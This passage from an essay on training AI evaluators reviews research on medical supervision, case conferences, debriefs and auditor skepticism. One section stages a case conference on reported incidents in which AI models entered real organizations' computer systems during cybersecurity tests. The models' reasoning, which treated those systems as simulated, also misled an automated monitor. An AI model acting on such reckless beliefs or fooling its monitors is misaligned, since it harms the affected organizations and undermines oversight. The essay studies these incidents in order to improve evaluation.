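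The hospital randomized patients, not physicians, so the selection of physicians into programs remains a possible explanation. About 30% of the top program's residents had attended one of the ten highest-ranked medical schools, compared with 3% of the other program's. Still, the two groups' patients were equally healthy, which is striking given how different the groups were. Most of these physicians were supervised residents, while Asch's obstetricians had graduated, and supervision may have hidden differences that would appear later. Doyle and colleagues also compared programs by prestige, which may be a poor guide to what trainees learn.

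### Habits that trainees carry with them

Training is a more likely explanation for differences in physicians' spending, because programs have little reason to select residents for how many tests they will order. George Washington University's *Doctors Trained in Higher Expenditure Regions Continue to Spend More* (2014) describes a study of primary care physicians who finished residency between 1992 and 2010. The sample included 2,851 physicians and nearly 492,000 patients on Medicare, the US government's insurance program for older people, according to the AMA's *Residency location affects physicians' spending patterns*. Just after residency, physicians trained in high-spending regions spent 29% more on average than those trained in low-spending regions. Across the whole sample, the gap was $1,847 per patient, or $522 after adjusting for differences in patients, physicians and communities.

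The gap lasted for up to 15 years after residency, and the researchers could no longer detect it among physicians 16 to 19 years out. A second study, of 3,075 physicians, found that the pattern persisted wherever physicians later practiced (summarized in AFP Journal, 2017). The second study adds little independent evidence, because the two studies share a researcher and cover physicians who graduated in the same years.

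The extra tests at the veterans' hospital brought no measurable benefit, though higher spending doesn't always mean worse care. Residents can evidently pick up wasteful habits on the same rounds where they learn to diagnose, just as Halsted's trainees learned an unnecessary operation. A novice evaluator whose senior accepts every plausible explanation from a developer may likewise learn to do the same, and keep doing it at the next employer.

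The next employer also shapes habits. *Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists* (Weng, Van Parys and colleagues, 2020) followed 2,714 internists who moved to a new region after residency. It examined their scores on examination questions whose right answer was the least intensive treatment, such as waiting to see whether a problem resolved. About ten years after residency, internists in the regions where treatment was most intensive scored around the 44th percentile on these questions, and those in the least intensive regions around the 53rd, after adjustment for their scores at the end of training. The difference is modest, each later examination had only about 16 such questions, and physicians choose where to move. Even so, the result suggests that good training can wear off in a workplace that rewards something else. A careful evaluator who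 joined a firm known for quick approvals might change in the same way.

### What supervision changes

A senior who reads a novice's transcripts may catch a mistake before the report goes out, and the novice may also learn to avoid that mistake next time. Only the learning lasts after the senior leaves, but most studies measure people's work while they are still supervised.

*Does clinical supervision of healthcare professionals improve effectiveness of care* (Snowdon, Leggat and Taylor, 2017) reviewed 17 studies in which more experienced health professionals guided less experienced ones. The review separated the process of care, such as whether staff followed guidelines, from its effects on patients' health.

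| What the studies measured | Studies that found an improvement |
|---|---|
| Process of care | 12 of 14 |
| Patients' health | 3 of 6 |
| Patients' experience of care | 0 of 3 |

In one group of emergency departments, residents supervised directly by a senior doctor followed 64% of the guidelines on average, compared with 55% for other residents, but their patients were no more satisfied. In studies of resuscitation, teams used defibrillator data to review their performance afterward. Teams at one hospital more than halved their pauses in chest compressions around each shock. Patients' neurological outcomes improved in a small study of children but not in a much larger one of adults.

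Process unsurprisingly improved more often than patient outcomes. A supervisor can get a resident to follow a guideline, but the patient's recovery also depends on the illness, the rest of the staff and whether the guideline is any good. A supervised AI evaluator could likewise check every log and still reach the wrong conclusion because the test was poor.

The count also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Only three of the 17 studies were randomized trials, and eight simply compared the same group before and after supervision began. Snowdon and colleagues left out deaths and complications because an earlier review had covered them. That review linked supervision to fewer deaths and complications in surgery and other risky procedures, but this may largely be because senior clinicians stepped in.

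In most of the successful programs, the supervisor watched the work directly. The resuscitation teams improved without this, but they had an exact electronic record of what they had done. Snowdon and colleagues conclude that supervisors may need an accurate picture of someone's performance to improve it. Someone supervising a novice AI evaluator would therefore do better to read the transcripts than to discuss the novice's summary of them, because the summary will leave out anything the novice failed to notice.

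Psychotherapy supervision often relies on such summaries. Therapists describe their sessions to a senior colleague, and many countries require this as part of training. *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025) pooled the controlled studies. Patients of therapists in the supervision programs under study had slightly milder symptoms afterward, by 0.24 standard deviations, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about twice that. Therapists' own competence rose by 0.95 standard deviations compared with therapists who got no supervision, though this estimate comes from only three comparisons. Different forms of supervision had similar results. Having a supervisor probably helps therapists, but there is not much evidence about which method to use.

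Some psychologists are more pessimistic. Daryl Chow, in the interview *Daryl Chow on Reigniting Clinical Supervision*, cites research by Tony Rousmaniere and colleagues in which supervision accounted for less than 1% of the variation in patients' results. But *Supervisor Variance in Psychotherapy Outcome in Routine Practice* (Whipple, Hoyt and colleagues, 2020) describes that research as looking for differences between supervisors and finding none. The figure would also be close to zero if every supervisor helped patients equally.

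Better evidence that supervised work teaches something lasting comes from a British maternity unit. In *Factors associated with adverse clinical outcomes among obstetric trainees*, Aiken, Aiken and colleagues studied 13,861 deliveries, including many by trainees who had just stopped working under direct supervision and now had to call a senior for help. In the first three months after this change, the odds that a mother would lose more than a liter of blood in a forceps or vacuum delivery were about two and a half times as high as in the rest of that year. All the trainees had passed the required skills assessments. Those who had done more deliveries under direct supervision had fewer hemorrhages among their patients once they worked more independently. This last result is suggestive at best, because only 15 trainees had worked at the hospital through both stages.

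### What years of experience add

In 2005, Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues reviewed 62 evaluations of how physicians' age or years in practice relate to their knowledge, their use of recommended treatments and their patients' health. Physicians with more experience did worse on some or all measures in 45 of the evaluations and better in only two.

Most of this research compared older and younger physicians at one point in time. An older physician may have learned treatments that later went out of date, which is different from getting worse with practice. Epstein, Nicholson and Asch (2013), in *The Production of and Market for New Physicians' Skill*, also considered the evidence weak because the studies were hard to compare and mostly concerned older surgeons. They instead followed 1,864 new obstetricians in Florida and New York from the end of residency.

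These obstetricians improved by about 0.18 percentage points a year, relative to established colleagues. Across the two states, obstetricians' complication rates kept falling for three decades after residency, but the yearly improvement shrank from about 0.21 points in the first decade to 0.05 in the third. *Provider volume and maternal complications after Caesarean section*, a study of roughly 21,000 operations in Canada, also found fewer complications among physicians with more years of experience.

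New obstetricians' performance in their first year predicted their later complication rates better than their years of experience did. Epstein and colleagues estimated that having 17 years of experience instead of one would lower an obstetrician's complication rate by 2.9 points. Obstetricians in the best quarter in their first year had complication rates 5.4 points lower in later years than those in the worst quarter. This gap doesn't prove lasting talent or good residency training, because most of it was associated with the hospital where each obstetrician began. Most of these physicians never changed hospitals, so it is unclear how much of the gap was due to their own skill and how much to the people and equipment around them.

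*Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) followed 170 therapists, who treated 6,591 patients, for about five years on average and up to 18. On average, patients' results got very slightly worse as their therapists gained experience, although some therapists improved and fewer patients quit early.

Liu, Bible and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Cannulation Skills for Hemodialysis*, had 52 dialysis nurses and technicians insert needles into a simulated arm 16 times each. Sensors recorded how quickly the needle reached the blood vessel and how often it went through it. Years of experience had almost no correlation with the scores (0.01). Expert nurses watched and rated each person, and their ratings matched the scores only loosely. One participant who did badly on most attempts got the highest rating, so even a supervisor who sees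 all the work can misjudge it.

*Quality of care associated with number of cases seen* (Hayashino, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2006) compared the test scores of 263 internal medicine trainees at 11 Japanese hospitals with the number of patients each trainee reported having seen. Each trainee worked through five written cases, from the first complaint to a treatment plan, and could not go back to change an answer. Scores rose steeply over the first 100 to 200 patients and then began to level off. Years since graduation made no difference to scores once the number of patients was taken into account.

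The Japanese trainees who had seen a larger share of patients with conditions like those in the test did no better than the others. Hayashino and colleagues suggest that general skills, such as taking a history and choosing tests, carry over from one illness to another. Trainees at one hospital known for its teaching had the second-highest average score, though they had seen relatively few similar patients. But the study compared different people on a single day, relied on their own estimates of how many patients they had seen, and could not adjust for how good they had been as students.

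Differences in feedback could explain most of these results. Beginners make obvious mistakes and have a senior colleague to point them out, so they learn a lot from early cases. Later the senior colleague is gone, the remaining mistakes are subtler, and people learn only from the results they can see. An obstetrician soon finds out that a mother is bleeding heavily, but a therapist whose patient stops coming may never learn whether the patient recovered or gave up.

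Visible results aren't always enough for people to improve, though. Dialysis nurses can usually tell when a needle has gone through a vessel, and Goldberg's therapists had access to their patients' symptom scores. Someone may also have to study the failures and decide what to practice. Scott Miller, a psychologist who worked on Goldberg's study and trains therapists to use patients' feedback, describes an agency where therapists did keep improving. They measured every client's progress and used the data to find their own weaknesses. They also had continuing supervision, an outside coach and deliberate practice of basic skills. The agency did all this at once and had no comparison group, so it is unclear which parts mattered.

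### How many evaluations a trainee might need

Nobody appears to have measured how many evaluations it takes to train an AI evaluator, so any number is an inference from other work. The Japanese study suggests 100 to 200 cases. If a case meant a complete three-week evaluation, 100 of them would take almost six years without a break, and by then the first models evaluated would be long obsolete.

A patient is probably more like one doubtful finding within an evaluation, such as a run that stopped for no clear reason or a developer's claim that doesn't quite match the logs. If a typical evaluation contains 15 such findings, a trainee would reach 100 to 200 in about 7 to 13 evaluations, or five to nine months of work. If it contains only five, that would take 20 to 40 evaluations, or one to two and a half years. Both figures for findings per evaluation are guesses, and an evaluation team could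 replace them by counting the findings in its own recent reports.

Two considerations favor the higher end. Fifteen findings about one model have more in common than 15 patients do, so a trainee probably learns less from them. The Japanese scores also leveled off on a written test, which may not capture everything that trainees were still learning. But a narrower skill may take fewer cases. *Evaluation of Suzor forceps training by studying obstetric anal sphincter injuries* examined 1,253 forceps deliveries and found that severe tears were more common when the resident had done fewer than 24. A trainee might learn to run one standard cyber test in about two dozen attempts but need far longer to learn to judge what its results mean.

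Whatever the number, it should count only findings that a senior has examined in the original transcripts and discussed with the trainee. The findings should cover several kinds of model, and more than one senior should review them so that one person's bad habits don't go unchallenged. The British trainees had their worst results just after direct supervision ended, even though they had passed their assessments, so a senior should probably keep rechecking a sample of a new evaluator's transcripts for the first few evaluations they lead alone.

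## Whether case conferences improve judgment

When a senior evaluator finds a mistake in a novice's transcripts, usually only the two of them learn from it. In a case conference, the whole team discusses the mistake. Surgeons have held these meetings, called morbidity and mortality conferences (morbidity here means complications), for about a century. Since 1983, US residency programs have had to run some form of case review.

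### How the conference works

Case conferences owe much to Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon who tracked what became of his patients in the early 1900s. According to *Quality Improvement Focused Morbidity and Mortality Rounds* (Churchill, Murphy and Smith, 2020), he wanted an "end-result card" listing the errors in each case, and a committee to follow up the results. Other physicians resisted because they didn't want people from outside medicine involved. Codman went ahead at his own small hospital and published his errors. If many hospitals had kept such cards, surgeons might have begun to doubt the radical mastectomy decades earlier.

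Modern conferences mostly discuss selected cases instead of following every patient. *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* (De Vos, Verhagen and Hamming, 2023) describes the usual steps. Staff report a bad outcome, and a designated clinician decides whether it merits discussion. Someone presents the case in a fixed order, along with relevant research and the hospital's own figures. Physicians who treated the patient know the most about the case but may feel ashamed, and a resident may be reluctant to speak frankly in front of the people who grade them.

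A moderator then leads the group in looking for causes. Some groups sort these on a chart under headings such as people, procedures and equipment, which makes it harder to stop at whoever made the last mistake. The group should decide who will change what, and by when, rather than conclude only that people should be more careful next time. A later meeting should check that the changes were made.

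Hospitals often skip that last step. In *Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences*, François, Prate and colleagues (2016) studied 59 conferences at three French university hospitals. Participants regularly checked on earlier decisions at only eight of them, and used a structured method to analyze causes at three.

### What the studies of conferences measured

Over a year, 42 of the French conferences produced 282 improvement projects, a quarter of which were new or revised checklists, protocols and policies. Departments carried out 76% of the projects at least partly, but assessed the effects of only 26%.

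François and colleagues gave each project up to six points for having a person in charge, a deadline, completion and an evaluation, and added up the points for each conference. Among the higher-scoring conferences, 81% used a standard slide presentation, compared with 29% of the others, and 94% kept a record of decisions, compared with 57%. The scoring method partly explains the difference in record-keeping, because the researchers found many of the projects by reading the conferences' own documents. A group that wrote its decisions down would therefore score higher even if it did no more than the others.

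*Assessment of the contribution of morbidity and mortality conferences* (Lecoanet, Vidal-Trecan and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 698 people at the same hospitals, in which about 90% were satisfied with how their conference was run. Among residents, 30% fully agreed that the conferences helped to train new physicians, compared with 42% of senior physicians. Residents changed units every six months, so they may have left before they could see any improvement.

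Evidence that case conferences benefit patients is thin. In *Perioperative Team-Based Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, Samost-Williams, Rosen and colleagues (2023) looked for studies of surgical conferences that brought together several specialties or professions. They found seven, none with a control group. One hospital's heart surgery rating rose from one star to three after it started monthly conferences, but the conferences were part of a larger improvement project. None of the studies measured judgment directly, though participants at one hospital said their diagnostic and surgical skills had improved.

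Better studies would be hard to do. As de Vos and colleagues explain, complication rates depend on so many things that researchers can't isolate the effect of one meeting. The particular errors a conference discusses are also rare, so a hospital could wait years to find out whether they had become less common. The weak evidence doesn't show that conferences fail, but an AI organization that starts one shouldn't assume it will improve anyone's judgment.

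### Stronger evidence from debriefs

A debrief, which the US military calls an after-action review, is similar to a case conference but shorter. People who have just finished a task discuss what they expected, what happened, why, and what to do differently. In 2013, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli pooled 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations. The 25% improvement they report is a change in rank, which would take an average performer from the 50th percentile to about the 75th. Without three unusually large results, the effect was 0.54, which is still large for debriefs that averaged 18 minutes.

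*A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2020) pooled 61 studies and found an effect of 0.79. That figure covers several kinds of training result, including attitudes and knowledge as well as performance, so it may not mean that debriefs work better than the earlier analysis suggested. The two analyses probably also share many studies.

Most of this evidence comes from training exercises. In the 2013 analysis, 40 of the 46 samples involved simulations, and many of the studies did not randomly assign people to debriefs. Effects were also nearly twice as large for subjective ratings of performance (1.07) as for objective measures (0.58).

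Debriefed teams usually repeat much the same task soon afterward. At a monthly conference, most of the audience had no part in the case, and their own next case will be different. The research therefore supports a 20-minute debrief after each evaluation, or after each known-answer case in training, more directly than it supports a monthly conference. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child-welfare agencies, notes that reviews work better when people can consult a video or documents instead of relying on memory. Evaluators usually have complete transcripts, which gives them an advantage over many other professions.

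It is less clear how formal a debrief should be. Keiser and Arthur found that highly structured debriefs worked better in the military but made little difference in healthcare.

### Hindsight bias and staged cases

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, people read about a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. In a further experiment, people tried to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but still couldn't ignore it.

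Outcomes also change how professionals judge one another. In 1991, Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anesthesiologists to review cases in which a patient was injured. Some cases had two versions that described the same care, one with a temporary injury and the other with a permanent injury. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

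This makes one result from the surgical conferences hard to interpret. After a hospital introduced a structured format, the share of complications that most participants considered avoidable rose from 23% to 54%. Samost-Williams and colleagues interpret this as better recognition of avoidable harm, which may be right. But a longer discussion of a case that everyone knows ended badly could also make the outcome seem more avoidable than it was.

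A conference can reduce the problem by withholding the outcome and having participants write down, at each decision, what they would do and how likely they think each explanation is. The moderator collects the answers before going on, so nobody can later claim to have been more suspicious than they were. A team that uses probabilities can also score them, as in the forecasting tournaments. Arguing for other outcomes helps too. Hal Arkes and colleagues found in 1988 that neuropsychologists showed less hindsight bias if they first gave a reason why each possible diagnosis might be correct.

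Participants will still suspect that something went wrong, since the case is on the agenda. The obvious remedy is to include cases that ended well. De Vos and colleagues' surgical department in Leiden reviews all of the past week's discharged patients, partly to learn from what went right. The presenter's bias is harder to remove, because a presenter who knows the ending will tend to pick out the facts that pointed to it. Showing long stretches of the original transcript would help. All this is a reasonable inference from the experiments, but they don't show that people who attend staged conferences judge the next case better.

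### An AI case in four stages

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models got into real organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's published accounts contain enough detail for a staged case conference.

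| Stage | What evaluators knew | What each participant writes down |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | A partner has built the exercises. The model's instructions state that it has no internet access. | What they would check first, and how likely it is that the exercise is sealed off |
| After the tests | Automated review generally covers only a sample of transcripts. | Which transcripts they would open, and why |
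| Late July | A search of 141,006 runs has found three incidents. The models' written reasoning often describes their surroundings as simulated. | How likely it is that the models believed this, and what would change the participant's mind |
| August | Staff gathering transcripts for METR find a batch that the search missed. | How likely it is that there are more incidents |

At the first stage, people relied on a sentence in the instructions. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor its partner knew that the connection was open, and careful checks beforehand could have exposed it. Trying to reach an outside website from the test machine would probably have taken a few minutes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation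 and to tell models not to use the internet, instead of telling them they have no access.

At the second stage, the evidence was already in the transcripts, but nobody had looked for it. The earliest incident happened in January and was discovered in August. Anthropic began searching on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test, and found the first three incidents by the next day. A participant who wrote "any run in which the model contacted an outside address" at this stage would have done very well.

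The third stage is the most useful for teaching skepticism. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to model misbehavior, because the models seemed to believe that everything they found was part of the exercise. In September, after further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased toward that belief. Researchers had rerun one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its transcript, with clearer signs that the systems were real. Its behavior barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognize a real system.

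In July, Anthropic assumed without checking that a model's account of its beliefs was accurate. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis, and attributed them to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. A model's reasoning also misled an automated monitor in much the same way. When Anthropic tested the monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning visible and about 50% with it removed. Human evaluators could try the same approach by reading what a model did before reading its explanation.

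September's conclusions are an imperfect standard for grading people's estimates, because Anthropic was investigating itself, its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant, and METR had not yet carried out the independent investigation it had agreed to do. Someone who gave the July explanation a 60% chance therefore made no obvious mistake, but a person who gave it 99% and could name no evidence that would change their mind has more to learn.

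In August, the question was whether the first search had covered everything. It had missed a batch that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Medicine's advice to look past individuals to the system needs some adjustment here. The "blameless postmortem" culture invoked in the July account is sensible for the staff involved. But a group that examined only the configuration mistake would miss the models' own conduct, which evaluators are there to judge. The group should also decide how to check its remedies. For instance, someone could pick ten evaluations three months later and look for a record of the isolation check.

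Many evaluators already know how this case ended, so it would work best with newcomers. Experienced teams would need cases they haven't read about, which are harder to get.

### Confidentiality and legal exposure

Physicians at a hospital conference can usually see the patient's whole record, but outside evaluators often can't share what they have seen. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which of them rested on redacted evidence, but a novice elsewhere who wanted to work through the case would lack most of the key evidence.

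Other reviews have had less redacted. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but it redacted nothing. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying its July incident, and they reported few important redactions.

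Removing names, as hospitals do, would protect little, because so few companies build the most advanced models that evaluators could often guess which one was involved. A team could instead hold closed conferences for people bound by the same agreement, and release cases to others once the technical details were too old to help a competitor. More cases may become available if companies follow METR's advice, reported by The Decoder, to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

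The law is another obstacle. Nearly every US state limits the use of medical peer-review records in malpractice suits, and a 2005 federal law protects certain safety information that hospitals report to specialized organizations. A patient's lawyer can still get the medical record, but often can't get records of the discussion in which a surgeon admitted to missing something. These laws were written for healthcare, so AI evaluators probably can't rely on them. If someone sued over harm from a model, their lawyers might ask for the sheet on which an evaluator had written "I should have opened those four transcripts."

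A developer can have its lawyers direct a review, which may keep the discussion confidential, but sharing it with outside evaluators, the people who could learn from it, can forfeit that protection. Lawmakers could extend something like the medical rule to AI, but it would need limits, since a company could otherwise hide evidence of wrongdoing by discussing it at a conference. The protection could cover what people say in the meeting and leave the transcripts, test results and resulting changes open to regulators and courts.

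## Whether skepticism can be taught and kept

A case conference may convince evaluators that they believed a developer's explanation too easily, but they may believe the next one just as easily a month later, when another release is two days away. Financial auditors have faced this problem for much longer, because their profession requires them to question what clients tell them. Researchers have spent years studying why auditors often fail to do so.

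The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Its standard *AS 1000*, which sets out auditors' general duties, defines professional skepticism as an attitude that includes "a questioning mind and a critical assessment of audit evidence". The rule alone hasn't been enough. In 2022, *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported that PCAOB inspections consistently raised concerns about auditors' care and skepticism.

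### A skeptical disposition and skeptical acts

*Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory* (Nolder and Kadous, 2018) points out that researchers mean different things by skepticism. Some treat it as a personality trait, while others call auditors more skeptical if they demand more evidence before accepting a claim.

The best-known measure of skepticism as a trait is a questionnaire that Kathy Hurtt published in 2010. People rate how far they agree with 30 statements about themselves, covering six qualities. Three concern evidence: a questioning mind, a willingness to suspend judgment and a desire for knowledge. A fourth is an interest in why people behave as they do, since auditors have to judge the people who supply the evidence. Hurtt also included self-esteem and independence of mind, because an auditor needs some courage to act on a doubt.

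Someone with a high score may still do nothing. In the imaginary cyberattack case, an evaluator could doubt the engineers' explanation about slow tools and accept it anyway, because rerunning the tasks would take a day that nobody has set aside.

Some international audit firms responded to the PCAOB's criticism by giving junior auditors Hurtt's questionnaire, telling them their scores and urging the low scorers to be more skeptical. Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey tested this practice in *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms’ Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*. A week after filling in the questionnaire, participants examined two simulated cases in which a customer's reply about what it owed didn't match the client's records. The firms' full method led to more skeptical acts and more accurate judgments than no feedback.

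The two parts of the method had different effects, though. Learning their scores made people check more but didn't improve their accuracy, while the prompt to be more skeptical made their judgments more accurate without more checking. The questionnaire scores also didn't predict who would behave skeptically, so the firms may have told some people the wrong thing about themselves. An employer choosing AI evaluators would probably learn more from watching candidates work through a doubtful transcript than from asking how skeptical they are.

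### Training people to look for other explanations

A review of research from 2013 to 2015, published by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), found few studies of how training affects auditors' skepticism. One of the more useful experiments concerns analytical procedures, a routine task in which an auditor compares a company's figures with what other information predicts and tries to explain any mismatch. Junior auditors are doing more and more of this work, though they do it less well than their seniors.

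Plumlee, Rixom and Rosman, in *Training auditors to perform analytical procedures using metacognitive skills* (2015), taught junior auditors to list possible explanations without rejecting any, and only then to test each one and eliminate those that didn't fit. One group learned both steps, another learned only the first, and a control group learned neither. Auditors who learned only the first step came up with more and better explanations than the control group. Those who learned both did better still, and were more likely to think of the correct explanation and choose it.

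Strategic Finance's *Improving Critical Thinking Skills* describes the second step. The auditor asks whether an explanation accounts for all the unusual facts, and whether it predicts things that haven't happened. Suppose the amount customers owe a company has risen sharply. Looser credit rules would explain that, but they should also have increased sales. If sales are flat, the auditor has to change the explanation or drop it. A basic session takes about two hours, and a course with practice and feedback takes about four.

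An evaluator can answer the first question by looking for a slow call near each of the four stops. The second question is easier to forget. If 30 other runs also had slow calls and carried on normally, the slow-tool explanation predicts stops that didn't happen, and an evaluator who read only the four transcripts would never discover this.

The experiment shows that auditors can learn to choose better among explanations once they know something is unusual, but training cases don't include pressure from an impatient client.

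In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported two experiments on weakening the biases that make people accept bad explanations. Participants either played a computer game or watched a video about common errors of judgment, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. The game, which gave players practice and personal feedback, reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced it by at least 19% at both points. These are large effects for a single session, but the tests covered the same biases as the lessons, so participants could easily guess what the researchers wanted.

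In a 2019 study, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tested whether the training carried over to a decision that gave no such hint. They gave the game to 290 graduate students, some before and some after a business case from their ordinary coursework. The case was a disguised version of the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Before the real launch, engineers and managers had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged seals and seen no clear pattern. The flights without damage had all taken place in mild or warm weather, and including them would have revealed the danger of a cold launch. Students who had already played the game were less likely to choose the worse option, which fit the case's initial assumption.

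This is the best evidence that skepticism training can affect a later decision. But the researchers relied on differences in when the programs had scheduled the training rather than on random assignment, so some other difference between the early and late groups might have contributed. The students also didn't risk annoying a client or getting a poor rating from a supervisor.

### Supervisors who mark down justified doubt

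Most investigations of red flags (signs that a company's accounts may be wrong) find an innocent explanation. The working paper *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* cites a study of 160 samples that auditors had tested, nearly 60% of which contained no misstatement. Of the practicing auditors who took part in the paper's own experiment, 26% had never found a material misstatement. An auditor who investigates every serious red flag will therefore often annoy the client and spend the firm's money without finding anything wrong.

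Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, examined how supervisors rate a junior auditor's skepticism. They described the same skeptical behavior to every supervisor and varied only whether the investigation found a misstatement. When it found none, supervisors rated the auditor lower, even though the doubt had been reasonable. Auditors in the field expected supervisors to do this.

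Junior auditors who consulted their supervisors during the investigation got better ratings, but those who found no misstatement were still rated lower than those who found one. Schaefer and Brazel, in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I*, add that this gap persisted even when the supervisors had approved the extra work themselves. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, a replication with the same main title as the original paper, found the effect in three more studies. They also tried recording in the audit's budget file that justified skepticism had caused the overspending, but this made no difference.

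Researchers disagree somewhat about what the gap means. In two experiments with practicing auditors, Marshall, Mullis and colleagues separated the effects of investigating, finding a misstatement and going over budget. They also found that supervisors rated auditors higher when they found a misstatement. But they concluded that supervisors were rewarding success rather than punishing failure, and that auditors who found nothing were not rated lower for going over budget.

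If Marshall and colleagues are right, a junior auditor risks little by investigating, at least in ratings, whereas Brazel and colleagues' results imply that not investigating would often be safer. The practical difference may be smaller than it seems. Audit firms commonly rank their staff against one another to decide on raises and promotions, so a bonus for the auditor who happened to find a misstatement lowers the rank of equally careful colleagues who didn't.

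AI evaluators could easily face the same incentives. Suppose an evaluator delays a release by two days to rerun the four tasks, and all four fail in the ordinary way. The rerun was justified, but the developer is annoyed and the team lead has to explain the delay. Few leads would remember this at the end of the year as a sign of good judgment. It might be better to withhold the outcome, as in a staged case conference, from whoever rates the decision to rerun the tasks. The experiments on auditors didn't test this.

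### When rewards backfire

The obvious remedy is to reward people for justified doubt even when they find nothing wrong. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) describes three experiments on this by Joseph Brazel, Justin Leiby and Tammie Schaefer.

The first experiment involved 112 auditors with three to five years of experience. All of them read a scenario in which they had recently done justified extra checking for a client. The checking had found nothing, irritated the client and gone over budget. Half then read that their manager had rated this work "exceeded expectations", and the rest read that it was rated "met expectations", which auditors don't regard as a reward. All of them then reviewed the client's sales, which had supposedly grown by 9% while other figures, such as the number of customers, had fallen by 1%, 21%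 or 41%, depending on the group.

Unrewarded auditors sensibly worried more about the 41% fall than the 1% fall. According to the working paper, 35% of them wanted more investigation of the smallest fall and 70% wanted it for the largest. Among rewarded auditors, the size of the fall made almost no difference, and only 44% wanted more investigation of the largest. They recognized that the figures conflicted but were less willing than unrewarded auditors to act or to tell their manager. Their answers suggested that the reward had surprised them. They treated it as good luck that was unlikely to recur, and preferred to stop rather than risk a worse outcome.

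Each group had fewer than 20 auditors, so the gap between 70% and 44% could be due to chance. Rewarded and unrewarded auditors were about equally likely to investigate when averaged over all three sizes of fall. The result is more credible because 36 other professionals reacted the same way in the second experiment. But 52 accounting graduate students became more likely to follow up after a reward. Brazel concludes that auditors learn this caution at work. That seems plausible, although students and professionals differ in other ways too.

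In the third experiment, half of 71 accounting students learned that their supervisor consistently supported justified doubt. Those students noticed and investigated red flags more often than the others, and consistent support had a larger effect than a single reward. This is encouraging for a new profession, which can shape what its first recruits expect. The experiment doesn't show that a supportive supervisor could change people who have spent five years learning not to make trouble.

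Supervisors seem more likely to support skepticism if their own workplaces supported it. NC State's *How to Build a Team of ‘Appropriately Skeptical’ Financial Statement Auditors* describes a survey of 127 people who evaluate junior auditors. They rated a fictional junior who had properly investigated a red flag and found an innocent explanation. Supervisors gave higher ratings if they were inclined to suspend judgment, had been rewarded for their own skepticism, or had worked where juniors and seniors regularly consulted each other. The researchers looked at 19 possible influences and found only these three to be strong, so the findings need confirmation. Still, they suggest that the habits of the first few AI evaluation teams could last a long time.

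Training may contribute to the problem. Audit firms usually teach skepticism with cases that contain a misstatement, so trainees learn that good skeptics find something. The working paper suggests adding cases in which doubt is justified but the accounts turn out to contain no misstatement. An instructor could then praise the decision to check before revealing the result.

Deadlines also weaken skepticism. In one survey that Schaefer and Brazel summarize, auditors said they often had more work than they could do without quality suffering, and 40% said their own judgment became impaired. In another, auditors said that inspections and reviews of their working papers made them more skeptical, unless they became preoccupied with producing enough paperwork to satisfy the inspectors. These are auditors' own impressions, but AI evaluators with three weeks to work before a fixed release date are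 probably susceptible to the same pressure.

### Trained physicians and wrong AI answers

AI evaluators increasingly have to be skeptical of an AI assistant as well as a developer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

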